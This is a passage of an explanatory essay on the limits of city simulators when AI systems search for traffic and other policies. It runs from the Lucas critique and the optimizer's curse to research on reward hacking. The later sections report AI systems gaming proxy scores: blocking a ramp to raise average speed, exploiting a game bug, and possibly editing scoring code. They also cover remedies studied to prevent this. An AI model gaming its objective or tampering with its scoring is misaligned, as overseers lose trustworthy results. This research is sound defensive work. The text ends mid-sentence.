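The mechanism itself may change along with the policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, raised this objection to the large statistical models that economists used to evaluate government policy, and it became known as the Lucas critique. Those models have the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ contains government policy and other outside influences, $\varepsilon_t$ represents random shocks, and $\theta$ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To test a policy, an economist changes $x_t$ and keeps $\theta$ fixed. But $\theta$ reflects how people decide to spend, invest and set prices, and those decisions depend on what they expect to happen. A policy that changes their expectations can change $\theta$ too.

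One of Lucas's examples uses Milton Friedman's theory that people base their spending on the income they expect to last. Suppose they spend 90% of any lasting increase and none of a windfall, and that two thirds of the past variation in income was lasting. A statistician would find that people spend 60 cents of each extra dollar on average, and that figure would fit the past. But it would be too low for a permanent tax cut, since people would spend 90 cents of each dollar, and too high for a rebate they knew would never be repeated, since they would spend none of it.

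A model that fits past data could still underestimate how drivers would respond to a toll. A modeller might estimate drivers' sensitivity to cost from short-lived jumps in fuel prices, which many people put up with. A permanent toll gives them a reason to sell a car or change jobs.

Lucas agreed that the economic models forecast well in the short term. They did so partly because forecasters kept correcting them. If an equation's predictions had been too high for several periods, forecasters lowered its constant term by the average error. This kept the next forecast close to reality even as people's behaviour gradually changed. A digital twin that constantly adjusts itself to sensor readings could predict tomorrow's traffic well for the same reason, but that would be little evidence that it could predict the effects of a toll.

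Lucas concluded that simulations with such models could "in principle" provide no useful information about the consequences of alternative policies. This seems too strong as a rule for city models. Lucas showed that $\theta$ can change, but not by how much, and a small increase in an existing parking charge may hardly affect it. Keynesian economists also disputed how much the critique mattered in practice, including whether it explained the rise in unemployment and inflation during the 1970s.

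Another response is to build simulated people who adapt. Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *ADAGE*, accept that agent-based models with fixed rules are open to the critique. They extend the AI Economist's two-level method to other tasks, such as calibrating a model. In one of their experiments, households see the tax rates along with their own wealth and income, then choose how much to work and save. A household's reward at each step is

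$$\log c - \frac{h^{1+\zeta}}{1+\zeta}$$

where $c$ is consumption, $h$ is hours worked and $\zeta$ controls how quickly extra work becomes unpleasant. Under the taxes the planner learned, households worked less, consumed more and saved less than they did without taxes. Nobody had to write a rule for each tax rate.

Evans and colleagues reasonably say that adaptive agents help mitigate the Lucas critique. The agents' reward formula stays the same under every tax, so the method assumes stable goals instead of stable behaviour. Goals probably change more slowly than habits, but if the formula is wrong about what people want, the agents will adapt in the wrong way. MATSim's agents have a similar limitation, because the modeller decides how much they mind paying a toll.

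### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose a city announces how many cars it expects on a bridge tomorrow morning, and drivers use the announcement to decide whether to go. Without any announcement, 12,000 cars would cross. If every two cars in the forecast persuade one driver to stay away, the actual number is

$$N = 12{,}000 - \frac{F}{2}$$

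where $F$ is the published forecast. If the city announces 12,000, only 6,000 cars turn up. If it announces 8,000, then 8,000 turn up and the forecast is right.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, a public forecast of human behaviour can still be correct after people react to it. The main condition is that people's reactions vary smoothly with the number announced. But to make such a forecast, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react, and can't learn that from data collected before anyone published forecasts like this. A backcast doesn't help either, because nobody in the past had seen the model's predictions.

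Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a city publishes a prediction that rents will rise sharply around a planned station, investors may buy property there and push rents up. Warnings of gridlock on the first day of a toll may keep enough drivers at home to prevent it. Either outcome would be a poor test of the model, which described a city where nobody had read the forecast. The effect is probably negligible for an obscure technical report, but it may be substantial for a toll that dominates the local news.

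### Side effects the model has no place for

These errors all affect outcomes that a model calculates. A policy can also have side effects on things the model leaves out, and the simulation won't show them.

In the Bologna study's basic version of the charge, the drivers of 86,500 vehicles switch to public transport, and another 59,000 vehicles count as "lost", meaning that the trip doesn't take place. The model drops both groups from its later calculations, so it can't show whether the buses become overcrowded or what happens to people who no longer make their trips. It also treats the whole charging area as a single zone, so the total would hide a street that gets much worse. Burzacchi and Pistore acknowledge that they left out effects on disadvantaged groups and recommend adding them.

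*LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) traces part of the problem to how people build conventional agent-based models. Modellers have to anticipate which factors will affect people's decisions and write a rule for each. If they overlook parents who drive because the walk to school feels unsafe, no simulated parent will drive for that reason. Language-model agents might raise reasons that nobody programmed, but researchers would first have to validate them against real residents, and someone would still have to record the consequences.

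Modellers also choose what to include partly based on what their clients want to manage. *Is there a Gap Between Promise and Practice* (Niehoff, Beier and colleagues, 2026) compared the ambitions of urban digital twins with their actual uses. The ambitions included viewing the city as a whole and involving its residents, but the working functions often focused on infrastructure and operational efficiency. An AI system that tests proposals in such a twin could find many side effects on pipes and traffic but miss those on friendships or small shops.

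A model can fit past data closely and still leave out something that a new policy would affect. For example, it could match every vehicle count from the last ten years without representing pedestrians at all. Analysts reporting the results of a policy test should say which effects the model estimated as zero and which it never calculated, because a decision-maker could easily assume that an effect missing from the results is zero.

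### Lee's requiem, fifty years later

Planners have had similar arguments before. In the 1960s, American cities and universities spent large sums on computer models of land use and transport. "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", a 1973 paper by the planning scholar Douglass Lee, argued that the models had not done what their builders promised. It listed seven of their "sins". Better data and computers have dealt with some of these much more successfully than others.

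| Lee's name for the sin | The complaint | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hypercomprehensiveness | Models tried to copy too much of the city and serve too many purposes at once | Little. Powerful computers make it easier to attempt even more |
| Grossness | Results were too coarse to help with real decisions | Much better. Models can now simulate each resident, though figures for single roads can still be unreliable |
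| Hungriness | Models needed enormous amounts of data | Much better for current conditions, but not for reactions to untried policies |
| Wrongheadedness | Models didn't behave in the way their builders claimed | Neither data nor computing power solves this |
| Complicatedness | Too many parts interacted for anyone to follow | Mixed. Analysts can run many variations to see what matters, but the models have grown too |
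| Mechanicalness | The computer's own procedures distorted the results | Rounding errors are a smaller problem, but SUMO's teleporting vehicles are a modern equivalent |
| Expensiveness | Models cost too much to build and run | Computing is far cheaper, though preparing data and checking a model still take skilled work |

Burzacchi and Pistore could estimate how many cars entered their part of Bologna in every five-minute interval, which is far more detail than modelers had in Lee's time. But whether peak traffic rose or fell in their results still depended on an assumption about drivers. Lee's complaints about cost and coarse results now carry much less weight, while the wrongheaded models Lee also complained about remain a serious problem for policy tests.

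Lee advised modelers to start with a particular policy problem and build a simple model for it. This still seems sound, although a simple model can now include much more than it could in 1973.

### Are there limits that better technology can't remove?

Moroni (2025) argues in *Insurmountable limitations of city-scale digital twins* that twins of whole cities face limits that no technology will remove. The argument starts from the difference between complicated and complex systems. An airport is complicated because it has many parts, but it has one owner and a clear purpose. A city is complex because its countless owners have different aims, and its order emerges from their interactions.

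Moroni then draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea of dispersed knowledge, the practical knowledge held by particular people in particular places, who often can't put it into words. A shopkeeper might sense which customers would still come if parking became more expensive, and might revise that judgement every week. Moroni argues that nobody can collect all such knowledge in a single mind or computer, because it doesn't exist anywhere as a coherent whole. A twin that records who owns each building still can't include the new uses its owners will think of next year.

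On this view, a twin of a whole city can predict only general patterns. It might predict that land prices fall with distance from the most accessible location, but not how steeply. Moroni accepts more specific predictions for parts of a city such as roads, water pipes and sewers, where the goals are clear and behaviour doesn't change much. He also thinks city-scale twins can help people explore plausible futures and find scenarios that contradict themselves.

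Moroni's argument is strongest for forecasts that cover decades, such as UrbanSim's, because people have time to invent things that no modeller thought of. It is weaker for the first year of a toll, because a model can predict how many drivers will take the bus if it has a good average response, even without knowing each driver's reasons. The argument is also theoretical, and doesn't measure how large the errors caused by missing knowledge would be. Moroni makes an exception for roads, but a road model that works well in normal conditions may lose its advantage when it is used to test a toll, because a toll is meant to change behaviour.

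Moroni adds that a city as a whole has no single goal, so it makes little sense to use a twin to make the city efficient. If an AI system finds a plan that saves drivers time but makes things worse for bus passengers, even a simulator that predicted both effects perfectly couldn't settle whether the city should adopt it.

### Adequate for a stated purpose

The opposing view is that a model can be useful without capturing a whole city. The philosopher Wendy Parker has developed this idea as "adequacy for purpose," which means judging a model by whether it is good enough for a particular use. Zhao and colleagues take the same approach to simulations with language-model agents. For example, they consider a model suitable for brainstorming if it merely reproduces a pattern, but inadequate for testing a policy under conditions nobody has observed.

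In the invented toll example, models A and B both predict that 10,000 fewer drivers will enter the centre. If the council has good independent evidence for that figure, it can use either model to estimate revenue. But it can't rely on either to decide whether to build noise barriers along the ring road until it knows what those drivers will do instead.

Ranking options can be easier than predicting their exact effects. Suppose three toll levels would reduce traffic in the centre by 5%, 10% and 15%, and a model overstates every reduction by 30%. It would predict 6.5%, 13% and 19.5%, which is still the right order. But the ranking is reliable only if the error affects all the options in a similar way. Suppose the council compares the toll with a parking levy that would add 1,000 cars to the ring road in both models. The toll adds 7,000 cars there in model A and removes 2,000 in model B. It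 is therefore worse than the levy for the ring road in model A and better in model B, so a council that used the wrong model would get the wrong ranking.

*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) offers a more hopeful approach to the limits of validation. It proposes using simulated outcomes in place of those nobody can observe, while separating what simulation and validation can constrain from what they can't. The simulated outcomes are credible to the extent that the simulator reproduces observable ones. That is a reasonable basis for a limited claim if the observations include responses to something like the new policy, so traffic counts from before a toll would not be enough to predict the toll's effects.

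A city model can be useful if it is adequate for its purpose, but that standard is demanding when the purpose is to find harmful side effects. A model may be adequate for predicting traffic in the charging zone, where the planners want an improvement, but inadequate for predicting effects on the ring road, the buses or the neighbouring district, where the harm would occur. The planners need separate evidence that the model is adequate for each of these.

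## Why searching for the best policy magnifies simulator error

The optimizer's curse is the part of a winning score that comes from luck, and it gets worse as an AI system tests more plans. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even when the estimates are unbiased.

### The best of a thousand useless plans

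Suppose an AI system proposes plans to reduce congestion, and none of them would change anything. The simulator's estimate for each plan contains an independent error. The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so about two thirds of the estimates are within 5 points of the truth. If the system tests $n$ plans and reports only the best, the average gain it reports is

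$$E[\max(y_1, \dots, y_n)] = \sigma m_n$$

where $y_i$ is the estimate for plan $i$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors, and $m_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The value of $m_n$ is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The best of 10 useless plans therefore appears to reduce congestion by 7.7 points, the best of 100 by 12.5 and the best of 1,000 by 16.2.

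The result doesn't depend on the plans being useless or on the bell curve. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for whichever plan is truly best, and that estimate is right on average. In symbols, with $\theta_i$ as the true effect of plan $i$,

$$E[\max_i y_i] \geq \max_i E[y_i] = \max_i \theta_i$$

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) derives the same inequality for robots trained in simulators and calls the excess the "simulation optimization bias".

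Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. In other auction experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some of the profit that theory predicted, while groups of six or seven lost money. Adding bidders makes it more likely that an overestimate wins, and adding candidate plans has the same effect.

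### How much of the gain is real

In practice some plans are better than others. Suppose their true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 points, while the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 4. The estimates then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the best of 100 plans again appears to gain 12.5 points. If both distributions are normal, the best guess at a plan's true effect is

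$$\hat{\theta} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}(y - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average true effect and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true effects. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the average. Here the fraction is 9/25, or 0.36, so the winning plan is worth about 4.5 points on average. A perfect simulator would have found a plan worth 7.5. The errors therefore exaggerate the benefit by 8 points and also lead the system to choose a worse plan.

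Testing 1,000 plans instead of 100 raises the winner's apparent gain by 3.7 points and its real gain by 1.3. In this example, more searching still finds a better plan, but simulator error accounts for most of the apparent improvement.

Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Shrinkage can change which plan comes first, but only if some estimates are more reliable than others. For example, an estimated gain of 6 points from a small change to signal timings, with an error of 1, shrinks to 5.4. An estimated gain of 10 from a novel road-pricing scheme, with an error of 4, shrinks to 3.6, which puts the scheme behind the signal change. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the right correction depends on what the decision-maker needs. A council may care mainly about choosing the best plan, or it may also need an accurate figure for its budget.

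$\mu$ and $\tau$ are hard to estimate. Meta can estimate such numbers from its many online experiments, but *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta, still warns that the results are sensitive to the assumed distribution of true effects, arguably more so after selection. A city that has only ever introduced one toll has very little to base that distribution on.

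The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors. When the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally gave the second figure as 0.22 but corrected it in 2007, attributing the mistake to an error in their simulation model.

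Transport planners face the same bias even without AI. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in Sweden's transport plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors and selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated benefit-cost ratios. The selected projects' costs and benefits each looked about 15% better than they were when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and about 30% better when it was 50%.

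Eliasson and Fosgerau also proved that requiring a higher estimated payoff makes the bias larger, so a council that raises its threshold after a disappointing project will make the problem worse. But the selected projects were still much better on average than projects chosen at random. It therefore makes sense to keep ranking plans by their scores, but not to trust the winner's score as a forecast of its payoff.

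### Harmful plans that pass by luck

A search can also find plans that pass a limit on side effects by luck. Suppose a council accepts a plan only if simulated traffic on neighbouring streets rises by 5% or less. One plan would really raise it by 8%, and the simulator's error for this figure has a standard deviation of 4 points. The chance that the plan passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\left(\frac{5 - 8}{4}\right) = \Phi(-0.75) \approx 0.23$$

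where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. A 23% chance of missing the harm is already uncomfortable. If the AI system tries 20 such plans and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.77^{20}$, or about 99%. The council may then see a single plan that met the limit and hear nothing about the failures. Li and Ke's system for relieving bottlenecks simulates at most seven plans per case, but with errors this large, at least one of seven such plans would pass 83% of the time.

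The council could set a stricter limit, but to keep the chance of accepting any of the 20 harmful plans below 5%, it would have to require simulated traffic on neighbouring streets to fall by at least 3.2%. That rule would also reject about 79% of plans that had no effect on those streets. Reducing the simulator's error works much better. If the error had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the original 5% limit would let through one or more of the 20 harmful plans only about 3% of the time.

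### Errors that more runs can't fix

The obvious way to reduce error is to run each plan many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run. Whether this works depends on where the error comes from. A simplified version of a model in Song, Nelson and Hong (2015), *Input Uncertainty and Indifference-Zone Ranking & Selection*, divides the estimate for plan $i$ into four parts:

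$$y_i = \theta_i + c + d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the true effect, $c$ is an error shared by all the plans, $d_i$ is a systematic error specific to plan $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise that changes with the seed. Averaging over $r$ runs divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt{r}$, but it doesn't reduce $c$ or $d_i$, because they are the same in every run of a plan.

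Suppose the 5-point error in the example of the useless plans combines noise with a standard deviation of 4 and plan-specific errors with a standard deviation of 3. Averaging 100 runs of each plan reduces the noise to 0.4 and the total error to about 3.03. The best of 1,000 useless plans still appears to gain 9.8 points, and even infinitely many runs would only lower this to 9.7.

Systematic errors often come from inputs that modellers estimate from limited data. In *Introductory Tutorial*, He and Song give the example of a business choosing how many customers its queue should hold. More space brings in more customers but makes them wait longer, which costs money. With the true arrival rate and service time, the best capacity is six. If the business misjudges either input, another capacity may look best. Further simulation will then only make the business more confident in the wrong answer,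 so it needs to collect more data on arrivals and service times.

Plan-specific errors also limit how finely a simulator can distinguish between plans. If those errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, Song and colleagues' formula implies that the better of two plans must lead by 7 points for an analyst to have a 95% chance of picking it, even with unlimited runs. With ten plans, the best must lead the others by 10.3 points.

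The shared error $c$ matters less for rankings because it cancels when an analyst subtracts one plan's score from another's. He and Song note that similar options tend to react similarly to a mistaken input, which makes them easier to compare. Two versions of a signal plan probably share most of their errors, but a toll and a tram line probably don't. Less of the error therefore cancels when an AI system searches across very different kinds of policy.

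A shared error also fails to cancel when the council compares a plan with a fixed limit. If the simulator understates traffic on neighbouring streets by 4 points for every plan, a plan that really adds 8% appears to add 4% and passes a 5% limit every time. Every recommended plan could therefore be harmful even if the simulator ranks the plans perfectly.

### Three kinds of exploitation

These calculations assume that the search finds favourable errors by chance. A system that learns from its scores can do worse, because when an error raises one plan's score, the system tries more plans like it. This is one way that Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, applies to simulators. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

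An optimizer can exploit a wrong objective even in a perfect simulator. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a designer who wants shorter commutes but scores a traffic system on average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But if a plan closes a direct road, where drivers covered 4 km at 20 km/h, and sends them on a 10 km detour at 40 km/h, their speed doubles while their trip lengthens from 12 minutes to 15. Pan and colleagues have tested how AI systems exploit such objectives in traffic and pandemic simulators. Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing the optimizer for straying far from normal behaviour, which reduces the danger but may also rule out an unusual plan that would have worked.

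Wrong dynamics are errors in how the simulated city behaves. Suppose a model lets any number of passengers board a bus. If the real buses have 600 spare places and a modest toll moves 500 drivers onto them, the model's prediction is fine. A much higher toll moves 5,000, and the model still predicts that they all arrive on time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to conditions where the usual link between the score and the goal no longer holds. The paper notes that the problem may not show up under weak optimization. A backcast that included only modest tolls wouldn't reveal it either.

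The third kind exploits the program itself. If a simulator's clock returned to zero at midnight, a trip from 23:50 to 00:20 would count as taking minus 23.5 hours, and an optimizer rewarded for saving time would favor plans that made more trips run past midnight. An optimizer could exploit SUMO's teleporting vehicles, a documented feature, in much the same way. If an AI system can edit the simulator or its scoring code, it can raise its score without changing the plan. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left active manipulation of the score out of its results because the models it studied weren't capable enough. AI systems are now far better programmers, so a tester should keep the scoring code where the system can't change it.

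Different kinds of exploitation need very different remedies, so it helps to know which kind has occurred. More traffic data would improve a model of crowded buses, but it wouldn't fix the clock or show whether a council cares about speed or commuting time.

### Is a good enough simulator safe to optimize?

It is partly true that a strong optimizer is harmless if the simulator is good enough. If true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 plans appears to gain 7.9 points but really gains 7.1, a difference few councils would complain about.

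But the calculation assumes that very large errors are almost impossible. Suppose instead that the same simulator has a fault that affects one plan in 1,000. Any plan that triggers it appears to gain 50 points but really makes congestion 10 points worse. Someone who checked 20 random plans against reality would have a 98% chance of missing the fault. The results of a search would be:

| Plans tested | Chance that a faulty result wins | Average simulated gain | Average real gain |
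|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 10% | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 35.4 | −2.9 |

The simulated gain keeps rising, while the real gain rises at first and then turns into a loss. *Decision System Engineering* describes a similar pattern in work on AI systems that generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest proxy score.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the general case, in which a score equals the true goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, optimizing the score does little damage. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, pushing the score higher can make the true result worse. City simulators probably have some rare, large errors, such as those that teleporting can cause. How common these errors are among the plans an AI system would propose has to be measured, and can't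 be inferred from average accuracy on existing traffic.

So the reply holds for a modest search among familiar plans, with an objective that measures what people want. For a wider search, the simulator has to be accurate for the plans the optimizer chooses, which are the ones most likely to depend on the simulator's errors. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about Smith and Winkler's result, suggests trying hardest to disprove the option that looks best. For a city, that means rerunning the winning plan with new random seeds to expose lucky noise, and testing it in a second simulator to look for errors that new seeds would repeat.

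## Experiments in which AI exploited a traffic, pandemic or social simulator

Much of the experimental evidence on simulator exploitation comes from tests that later teams have reused, and concerns wrong objectives rather than wrong dynamics or program bugs. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained control rules in four simulated environments: highway traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak based on data from Austin, Texas, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. The traffic simulator, Flow, extends SUMO.

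In each test, the researchers train a control rule on a proxy objective, then score it on a "true" objective that they left out of training. Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies, each with a flaw that a human designer could plausibly introduce.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true score fall? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
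| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
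| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The team strengthened the optimizer mainly by giving the control rule's neural network 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters. The true score fell in five of the nine tests. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, when the control rule switched to a different kind of behaviour.

### The car that stopped merging

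In one traffic test, cars merge from an on-ramp onto a busy highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the control rule sets the acceleration of a few automated ones. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards the average speed of all the cars.

Small networks learn to ease the automated car into the traffic, which slows the highway cars a little. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp. The highway cars no longer have to make room, and because they greatly outnumber the cars on the ramp, the average speed rises. But the average commute gets longer because the car on the ramp stays stopped.

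Average speed and average journey time can rise together, as in this invented example. Suppose nine highway cars slow to 72 km/h to let in a tenth, which is travelling at 54 km/h. The average speed is 70.2 km/h. If the tenth car stops instead and the others speed up to 90 km/h, the average rises to 81 km/h. Over a one-kilometre stretch, the nine drivers each save 10 seconds. If the tenth car takes more than about two and a half minutes to cover that stretch, its delay outweighs their combined saving and the average journey time rises.

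A tester who had looked only at the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally and had no warning of what larger ones would do. A city should therefore repeat its tests if it upgrades the AI system that proposes its traffic plans, even if the simulator and the objective haven't changed. The change in behaviour doesn't require an especially powerful AI, since these networks were tiny by current standards. The one that Pan and colleagues used as a trustworthy example for this test had a single hidden layer of four units.

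Factors other than network size also affected the true score. In a traffic test, finer control over acceleration lowered the true score while the proxy score stayed roughly constant. In the Riverraid test that gave smooth movement too little weight, larger networks had done no harm, but longer training eventually lowered the true score.

Checking the proxy against existing traffic may not reveal the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues noted that higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving, but Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true scores were negatively correlated under their trained control rules.

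The test that measured speed only near the merge most resembles a familiar planning mistake. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways because monitoring every road would cost too much. An optimizer could then raise the measured speeds by pushing congestion onto local streets.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad control rules automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted rule. They measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen bad rule a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. On the average-speed test, three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. The third also did best on the pandemic test, with 88%, but scored only 57% when the proxy measured speed near the merge. Each test included only 10 to 23 control rules, so these figures are imprecise, but no detector was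 reliable across the tests.

### Early lockdowns and a motionless plane

In the pandemic simulator, the control rule can tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions each day, on a five-stage scale. It receives test results but not the true number of infections. One proxy counted public health and the economy but left out the political damage from restrictions.

Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues still counted this as a failure because strict rules may provoke unrest if they come before people see clear signs of an outbreak, and their true objective penalized that.

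Whether this was a failure depends on how much political cost should count. A health official might prefer the early lockdown. The same issue arises in the insulin test, where Pan and colleagues treated the patient's costs as the true objective and health risk as the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues later did the reverse. In each experiment, the researchers chose which objective to call "true". The experiments still show that an optimizer will sacrifice something its score leaves out, but they can't show how much the loss matters.

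In the game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded an AI for keeping a plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some of the resulting control rules exploited a bug in the program that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so the plane survived without shooting. SimTIO's ban on extra teleports guards against a similar exploit in SUMO.

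### Why these tests can't reveal wrong dynamics

In the traffic and pandemic experiments, AI exploited a wrong objective. The experiments couldn't have revealed whether it also exploited errors in how simulated drivers or infections behave, because the same simulator produced both the proxy score and the true score. If the simulated drivers brake more smoothly than real ones, for example, both scores contain that error.

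Pan and colleagues cite a hide-and-seek experiment that comes closer to showing AI exploiting a simulator's wrong dynamics. The simulated play area lacked the fence that a real playground would have, and the hiders learned to run away from the seekers forever unless the researchers penalized them for leaving the area.

To show that an AI had exploited wrong dynamics in a traffic simulator, researchers would need to train a control rule there and then test it elsewhere, such as in a simulator with a different model of driving or on a real street. If the rule lost its advantage, they would still have to trace the loss to a particular error in the first simulator, because performance can also fall for ordinary reasons, such as a different mix of traffic. Tests with only one simulator provide little basis for estimating how often AI systems exploit wrong dynamics in traffic or economic models.

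### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Later researchers used the same environments to test remedies. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method of penalising a system for behaving differently from a familiar control rule, such as one that imitates human driving. They say a system has exploited a proxy if its true score is lower than the familiar rule's.

The penalty can apply to actions or to the situations those actions lead to. The insulin test shows why this matters. A control rule that gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step looks almost normal if one compares only its actions, but the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each situation occurs. Their preferred measure of departure is

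$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{q_i} - 1$$

where $q_i$ is the share of time that the familiar rule spends in situation $i$ and $p_i$ is the share that the new rule spends there. (In the full version, a "situation" can include the action taken in it.) Suppose a car stands still on the ramp 1% of the time under the familiar rule. If the new rule raises this to 2%, $\chi^2$ is about 0.01. If it raises it to 50%, $\chi^2$ is about 24.

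Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the change in the true score:

$$\frac{\Delta T}{\sigma_T} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta P}{\sigma_P} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta T$ and $\Delta P$ are the changes in the true and proxy scores. Under the familiar rule, $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_P$ are the scores' standard deviations and $r$ is their correlation. With an $r$ of 0.6, the new rule in the 2% case is guaranteed to improve the true score if it raises the proxy by more than 0.08 standard deviations. In the 50% case, the guarantee requires a gain of more than 3.9 standard deviations.

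The guarantee applies only if every situation that arises under the new rule also arises, at least occasionally, under the existing one. This is a serious limit for policy tests because the guarantee does not cover a city's first toll.

The penalty worked much better for traffic than for the pandemic. The table shows median true scores from five training runs, and scores closer to zero are better.

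| Control rule | Traffic | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rule | −2,280 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy with no penalty | −57,380 | −29.57 |
| Best penalty on actions | −1,290 | −12.20 |
| Best penalty on situations | −1,150 | −10.24 |
| Trained on the true objective | −930 | −2.65 |

Without a penalty, the traffic score was about 25 times as bad as under the familiar rule. With the best penalty on situations, the AI achieved 84% of the improvement it achieved when trained on the true objective. In the pandemic test it achieved only 21%, so the penalty prevented the damage but the AI gained few of the possible benefits.

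These results also somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work for a city, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the best true score. A city that uses a proxy because it can't measure the true objective couldn't choose the strength this way. Staying close to familiar behaviour might also protect against errors in a simulator's dynamics, since modellers usually calibrate simulators on existing conditions, but these experiments didn't test that.

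### Repairing the score with human judgements

If the familiar rule is poor, staying close to it isn't very useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects the proxy score instead. Its method trains a control rule on the current score, runs that rule and a reference rule in the simulator, and asks a judge which of two runs is better. It then learns a correction to add to the score and repeats the process.

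The method changes the proxy score as little as possible. It is designed to leave the scores of two runs alone if the proxy already ranks them correctly, and otherwise to favor lowering the worse run's score over raising the better one's. In the merge example, it would learn to deduct points for blocking the ramp. Adding points for everything the reference rule did could teach the system to copy that rule's mistakes.

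Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method with several others, including penalties on departure and learning a score entirely from judgements. Over nine training runs, their method did significantly better than every alternative in at least one round of judgements in every environment except traffic, which was one of four. No alternative did significantly better than it in any environment once the judgements began. The method worked even with a reference rule that acted at random, because the comparison only had to show what was wrong with the other run.

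The judges, however, were simulated. A program chose between runs using the true objective, with some randomness:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(T_A - T_B)}}$$

where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the true scores of the two runs. If A scores 2.2 points more than B, the program prefers it 90% of the time. Such a judge makes random mistakes but has no blind spots. Real residents who saw a video of the highway and not of the ramp might consistently prefer the run with the blocked ramp, and collecting more of their judgements wouldn't help.

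The comparisons would also take people a long time. Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic and 6,241 for the pandemic. At one minute per comparison, a single round of the pandemic test would take 104 hours. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubled the randomness in a simple grid world, the results got worse.

A repaired score can also fail again under a stronger optimizer. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new control rules on the repaired scores for longer than during the repair, the results held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tests but eventually got worse in the insulin test. They recommend training no longer than during the repair, which is sensible but hard to enforce if a city later buys a more capable system.

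### Preparing for the worst objective

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more pessimistic approach. They consider every possible true objective that has a given correlation with the proxy under familiar behaviour, then look for the control rule that does best under the least favourable one. With scores in standard deviations, the guaranteed gain over the familiar rule is

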